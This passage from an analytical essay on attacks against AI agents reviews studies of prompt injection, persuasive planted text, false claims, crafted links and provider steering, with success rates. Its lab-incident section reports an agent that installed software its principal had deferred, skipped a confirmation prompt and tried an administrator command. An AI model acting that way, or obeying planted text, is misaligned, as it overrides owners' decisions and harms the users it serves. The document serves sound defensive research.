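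Korgul and colleagues built the planted text from five components:

- **What to click:** a button or a hyperlink.
- **Persuasion principle:** one of seven from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as social proof, the appeal to what others have done.
- **Manipulation method:** one of five techniques aimed at language models, such as supplying fake reasoning steps or telling the model to ignore earlier instructions.
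- **Location:** where on the page the text appears.
- **Tailoring:** whether the text mentions the user's task.

The main test combined every principle with every method on all 18 tasks, without tailoring the attacks, for 630 cases per model. Across six models, 25% of attacks succeeded (948 of 3,780). The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 17%, but it completed only 22% of its tasks when not under attack, so its limited ability may have kept the rate low.

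Korgul and colleagues report each principle's share of the 948 successes. Each principle had 540 attempts, which gives these success rates:

| Principle | What the text appeals to | Successes in 540 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Others have already done this | 172 | 31.9% |
| Consistency | The agent has done this before | 170 | 31.5% |
| Reciprocity | The writer will return the favour | 134 | 24.8% |
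| Scarcity | Access will end soon | 130 | 24.1% |
| Authority | A policy or administrator requires it | 130 | 24.1% |
| Liking | The writer is friendly and grateful | 113 | 20.9% |
| Unity | The writer and agent are on the same team | 99 | 18.3% |

The most effective persuasion principle depended on the model. Authority did only moderately well overall but was the most effective principle on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that the best technique for persuading chatbots depended on the kind of harm.

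TRAP can't show how much persuasion adds, because every planted text used one of the seven persuasion principles. The other components mattered at least as much. Telling the model to ignore its instructions worked in 14.6% of attempts, compared with about 30% for each of the three best manipulation methods. In a controlled comparison on one email task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked the planted button 46% of the time and the planted link 6%.

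Rewriting up to a fifth of the text to mention the user's task also raised the average success rate, from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a restaurant task. Korgul and colleagues call these the two most vulnerable tasks, which is hard to reconcile with starting rates so far below the 25% average. An outsider would have to guess the user's task correctly to tailor the text this way.

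Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 71 (88.8%) also worked on DeepSeek-R1. Those 71 made up only 26.0% of the 273 attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop attacks against the strongest model and expect them to work on weaker ones. However, the two percentages differ only because DeepSeek-R1 was vulnerable to more attacks. The overlap itself is real, since chance would have produced about 35 shared cases.

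TRAP counts a single click as a successful attack, because the attacker then controls everything on the next page. This threshold is reasonable, but an agent might leave that page immediately, so TRAP's 25% success rate isn't comparable with rates for completed theft.

The attacker in TRAP is an outsider who puts persuasive text on a page, and the agent misjudges who asked it to click. The outsider uses the same tactics as a persuasive user but has none of the user's authority, so the agent should still ignore the text and finish the task. Because both users and outsiders can use persuasion, it is better understood as a technique than as a type of attacker.

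### False claims without instructions

Planted text can also work without any instruction, as the forged invoice does. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that false, biased or incomplete information can redirect an agent just as well, and sorts attacks by where the text comes from and what it contains:

| | Text from the user | Text the agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
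| Malicious data | Persuasive requests | Attacks by content |

For example, a ticket seller could instruct agents to ignore cheaper competitors, or it could falsely promise to refund 90% of the price. An agent looking for a cheap ticket might buy from the seller in either case, but a detector that looks for commands would miss the refund offer because it doesn't contain one.

Schlichtkrull also argues that true and false claims generally look alike, so an agent can't identify a lie from its wording, and that developers can't just train agents to resist persuasion, because an agent that never let new information change its conclusions would be useless for research or shopping. Some people already exploit this weakness. Schlichtkrull cites fake eBay listings for scarce graphics cards, which were meant to trick bots and included warnings to keep human readers away.

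Provenance checks help only when the lie is about who sent a message. If the mail software can establish that an invoice didn't come from the printing firm, the agent has a good reason to reject its account number. But the refund offer does come from the seller, and the agent can confirm that without learning whether the seller will keep the promise. SA-CUA compares values with a trusted record, which works for account numbers the owner already has, but nobody has a trusted record of a new seller's honesty.

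Schlichtkrull therefore wants agents to check facts. The agent would pick out the claims worth checking, look for independent evidence, assess the source, decide what to believe and explain its decision to the user.

To test part of this, he gave 19 models 60 misleading documents and asked whether to include each one in a summary for the user. On average, the models included 88.6% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 included the fewest, at 61.7%. When he added a sentence refuting the document and a critical note about its source, Sonnet 4 included none, and GPT-4.1's rate fell from 90.0% to 6.7%.

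Models can use good evidence when they have it, but Schlichtkrull gave them the refutations, which a real agent would have to find. He notes that the best automated fact-checkers get only 60–65% of real-world claims right. All the test documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Including a dubious document in a summary is also much less serious than sending money, and Schlichtkrull advises care in letting agents make payments.

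In the refund scam, an outsider attacks through a page, but the agent makes neither of the usual mistakes, because buying a ticket is acceptable and the user asked for one. The agent must also judge whether the information on the page is true.

### Outside text in the user's own message

If the shop owner copies a supplier's email into the chat and asks her agent to deal with it, any instruction in the email reaches the model under the role "user". A crafted link could do the same with only a click from her. If a browser lets a web address carry a request for its agent, an outsider can write the request and hide it behind a link. When the owner clicks, the request reaches the model as if she had typed it.

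Here an outside attacker's instruction reaches the agent through the user's own channel. The agent mistakes it for the user's request because the software labels it as user input. Training the model to respect role labels could then make things worse, since the model would follow the attacker's instruction more faithfully.

The fix has to start in the software, which can record which words the user typed and which came from the clipboard or a link. When a link fills in a request, the software could also show the whole request and wait for the user to send it. Pasted text is harder to handle because users sometimes want the agent to follow instructions they paste, such as steps for fixing a printer. The software can mark the text as someone else's, but the agent may still have to ask what the user wants done with it.

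Forwarded text can cause trouble even when its writer means no harm. Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, describe an incident at a university lab. The agent worked through a chat app and ran commands, so the case is only indirect evidence about agents that operate screens. It unfolded like this:

1. The head of the lab asked two agents about a tool for developers. The lab's main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended installing it immediately. An oversight agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, objected. The head decided to wait, and the oversight agent told the main agent to stand down.
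2. Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion. The thread included installation commands, but nobody had written it for an AI agent.
3. When he asked for the day's insights, the agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem it had found.
4. He replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent treated this as approval and began installing the tool straight away.
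5. A confirmation prompt stopped the installation, so the agent ran the command again with an option that skips the prompt. This installed 107 components and overwrote the list of the agent's 17 existing skills. The agent then installed a package for the whole system and tried an administrator command, which failed because it lacked permission.

The head noticed and stopped the agent about twelve minutes after the exchange began. The oversight agent found and removed the system-wide package in a later review, but no one noticed the rest of the damage until a fuller review days later.

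Cuadros and Maiga propose the term "ambient persuasion" for ordinary content that precedes an agent's unauthorised act but wasn't designed to manipulate the agent. They present the term as provisional, which is wise because a single case can't show that the thread caused the installation. The agent already favoured the tool. It had unrestricted access to the command line, no rule about installing software, and instructions both to ask when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking. The ambiguous "continué" may have mattered more than anything in the thread. Cuadros also built and operated the system, and the researchers identified the thread's persuasive features only afterwards. To test the thread's effect, researchers would need to repeat the conversation with and without it, keeping everything else the same.

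Whatever the cause, the agent misjudged who had asked for the installation, and the earlier decision against it existed only as a message. A software block would have prevented the installation however the agent interpreted "continué". The confirmation prompt also failed as a safeguard because the agent could skip it.

### Content that the user plants

The employee could reverse the trick by writing a false notice that the printing firm has changed banks, saving it in the shop's shared folder, and asking the agent to update the payment details from the files there. The attacker is then the user, but the false notice reaches the agent through the environment, as in some of DTap's direct attacks.

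This has advantages for him over typing the account number into the chat. A filter that checks only his messages finds a routine request. The notice may look like independent evidence, and he can claim that a fraudster fooled him too if the owner later checks the log.

Both of the agent's judgements can fail here. It may assume that somebody with authority wrote the notice, and then see no reason to ask whether changing the account is acceptable. Even if the agent can't tell who wrote the file, it would help to follow the rule that users can give a document only as much authority as they have themselves, as when they tell an agent to follow the company wiki. If the employee isn't allowed to change account numbers, he can't authorize the change by pointing the agent to a file.

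The employee's trick could also backfire against SA-CUA, which trusts the user's message but checks files. Lying in the chat would work better for him there.

### A provider that steers the agent's suggestions

Some agents make suggestions before the user asks for anything. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a company could get such an agent to promote its product. In the study, the company controls only the text attached to the product, not the facts in its public record, and knows nothing about the user.

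The company compensates by planting general instructions for the agent to focus on the product, connect it to whatever the agent knows about the user, and offer help with adopting it. The agent fills in the personal details, so the company can benefit from private information without seeing it.

Wang and colleagues ran 144 cases in each of three simulated environments. GPT-5 was the assistant, and one of six language models simulated the user. The table shows how often the simulated user approved the company's product.

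| Environment | Ordinary product text | Planted directions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 points |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 points |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 points |

Connecting the product to the user seems to have mattered most. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, telling the agent to focus on the product raised approval from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding an instruction to connect the product to the user raised it to 79.9%. Adding offers of help without that connection lowered approval from 43.8% to 34.0%. All three instructions together produced 88.2%.

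The attack worked differently in PARE and ProPerSim. In PARE, the agent recommended the product more often, and simulated users also became much more likely to accept a recommendation (about 87%, up from 22%). In ProPerSim, acceptance rose only from 73% to about 80%, so most of the gain came from more frequent recommendations.

These users were language models reading another model's sales pitch, and real people might be more suspicious or less attentive. The products always met the user's main requirements, so the harm was often a worse purchase rather than an outright loss. Wang and colleagues didn't test defences. In a separate test of 25 longer conversations, the planted directions raised full approval from two cases to six.

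The provider has a legitimate place on the page but is still an outsider. It has permission to describe its product, not to direct the user's agent, so the agent misjudges who has asked for the promotion. A check like Task Shield, which compares an action with the user's stated task, has less basis for comparison when the agent is choosing what to suggest. Confirmation is also weaker than usual. The user is honest and makes the final decision, but the provider has steered the agent that asks for approval and now persuades the user through it.

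### Harm that starts with an innocent request

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced OS-BLIND, a set of 300 desktop tasks in which the user's instruction always sounds harmless. One task might ask the agent to forward a document that turns out to contain confidential passwords. An agent fails a task if it causes the harm in any of three runs.

| System | Threats in the environment (159 tasks) | Harm from carrying out the task (141 tasks) | All 300 tasks |
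|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.7% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, directed by GPT-5 | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 100.0% | 95.0% | 97.7% |

Some of the 300 tasks involve an attacker. The 159 environmental tasks include phishing pages, scam emails and deceptive pop-ups, and some of the other 141 involve malicious scripts, which somebody must have written. The document with passwords is a better example of harm that nobody intended.

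In the tasks without an attacker, the agent knows who asked but fails to notice that the act is unacceptable. Ding and colleagues describe three forms of this failure, each needing a different remedy. Sometimes the agent doesn't check the content, as when both Claude models ran setup scripts without reading them, and an automatic scan of the script could help. Sometimes the agent sees the problem but proceeds, as when Opus 4.5 read an abusive message and forwarded it. And sometimes the agent checks but is deceived, as when Sonnet 4.5 took fake pop-ups for real system messages, although Opus 4.5 recognised them as fake.

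When the agent sees the problem, whether its response is a failure depends on what counts as harm. Opus recognised a sports-betting site and still wrote the user a strategy guide, which some companies would forbid and others would allow. Forwarding an abusive message could be right if the recipient handles complaints. OS-BLIND's failure rates therefore partly reflect its authors' view of what an agent should refuse.

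When the Claude models did refuse, they almost always did so at the first step. Checking should continue after that, because the harm in these tasks often becomes visible only later.

Dividing a task among agents made harmful outcomes more common. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had refused when working alone and replaced the original request with another model's list of subtasks. The rate of harmful outcomes rose to 79.1%, from 27.9% when Sonnet worked alone a second time and refused less consistently. GTG-1002's operators had split up their attack to hide its purpose from Claude, whereas ordinary software split up these tasks to organise the work. Larger subtasks may help. In another test of 80 tasks, the coordinating model refused 15 when it had to write one broad instruction, but only 5 when it could write ten small ones.

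Earlier conversation can influence an agent even less directly. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent about one subject changes how it works on another, an effect they call persuasion propagation. For example, an agent might be given an argument about climate engineering and then research ways to quit smoking. Agents given a persuasive argument spent 56% longer on web research than those given a neutral conversation, and visited 16.3% more sites.

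Agents that had no earlier conversation took 83 seconds on average, compared with 96 after persuasion and 61 after neutral conversation, and they visited about as many sites as the persuaded agents. So the neutral conversation may have made agents do less, rather than persuasion making them do more. Research activity also rose whether or not the agent had changed its stated opinion.

Jeong and colleagues mainly used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, whose behaviour varied a lot between runs. They measured changes in how agents worked, not harmful acts. Their results suggest that testers should control for earlier conversation, but don't show that an attacker could use it to steer an agent towards a chosen harm. Neither of the agent's two judgements clearly fails in their experiments.

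### Shared devices and delegated tasks

The word "user" can refer to the person typing, the owner of the account or the person who authorised the task. These are usually the same person on a private laptop, but may be different people on a family tablet, an office computer or a phone that a carer operates for a relative. AXIS allows for a stranger at a shared kiosk. Like that stranger, the employee in the changed-account fraud has the advantage of using a screen where someone else has logged in.

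Authority over an agent therefore depends on the person's identity and is limited to certain acts on certain accounts, often for a limited time. A login can't establish all this, because it shows only that someone entered the right password at some point.

A person can lack authority without being malicious. For example, a child might ask an agent to buy a £40 game on a parent's account. Buying a game is acceptable and the child means no harm, but the child doesn't have the authority to make the purchase, so the agent should ask the parent. If the agent buys the game, it has correctly identified the child as the user but wrongly assumed that this user can authorize the purchase.

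Delegation makes authority harder to trace. The shop owner may ask an employee to handle the bills, the employee may ask an agent, and the agent may pass part of the work to a second agent. No one in this chain should be able to pass on more authority than they received. But the second agent may see only an instruction to enter a number and click "Pay", with no sign of what the owner allowed.

The owner's limits could apply to every agent that works on the task. For example, the software could check each payment against her list of payees and weekly maximum. Similar limits would cover the child and the lab's overeager agent, though honest but unusual requests would still have to wait for approval.

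### Keeping, extending or replacing the two attackers

The two-attacker division classifies cases by who is attacking, on the assumption that this determines most other facts about the case. Separately recording the channel, the writer's authority and the intent of anyone involved shows where that assumption fails.

| Case | Channel | Authority over the act | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive text in TRAP | Page | None | Harmful |
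| Seller's false refund offer | Page | None needed, since the text gives no instruction | Harmful |
| Instruction behind a crafted link | User's message | None, though the label suggests otherwise | Harmful |
| Thread forwarded in the lab | User's message | None; the head had authority but hadn't approved | Harmless |
| Employee's planted notice | File | No more than the employee has | Harmful |
| Provider's product text | Product listing | None over the agent | Commercial gain |
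| Document containing passwords | User's request and a file | The user's, though the user may not know the contents | Harmless |
| Child's purchase | User's message | None over the account | Harmless |

The best argument for keeping just two categories of attacker, user and environment, is that both are concrete enough to test. A researcher can give each attacker a goal, a number of attempts and a set of powers, then measure the results. Most published tests already fit one category or the other, and the two differ in important ways, such as whether the attacker sees the agent's replies. Because the number of test cases is limited, adding categories would also leave fewer for each.

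Extending the division would keep older results usable and cover cases they omit. Cuadros and Maiga do something like this when they classify failures by whether anyone intended them and whether the trigger came from the task or the environment. A longer list could include entries for accidents, providers and unauthorised users, but the entries would overlap. The employee's planted notice would still belong under both "user" and "planted content", and a browser that lets a link fill in the chat box would need another entry.

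Channel, authority and intent are worth treating as separate questions because different parties can answer them. Software can record the channel, and the account's owner can define who has authority over what. Intent is usually the hardest to establish, and often only an investigator can do it after the event. The agent doesn't always need to know the intent, since it should decline to spend the parent's money whether the person asking is a child or a thief. Intent matters more for deciding whether to refuse a user who does have authority, and for deciding afterwards whether to ban someone or just explain the mistake.

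Separate questions also have drawbacks. Their answers combine in more ways than anyone could test, and the three questions about channel, authority and intent still do not cover the seller's false offer, which requires a fourth question about whether the information is true.

The separate questions should replace the two-attacker division in designing safeguards and recording incidents, because a designer who asks only "user or outsider?" would misclassify the crafted link and the child's purchase. The persuasive user and the outsider who plants content should remain standard test cases, with well-defined answers to each question. Of the mixed cases, the crafted link and the user's planted file would be the most useful additions to those tests. In both, the attacker doesn't use the usual channel, so the tests would show whether a safeguard responds to the channel or the attacker.
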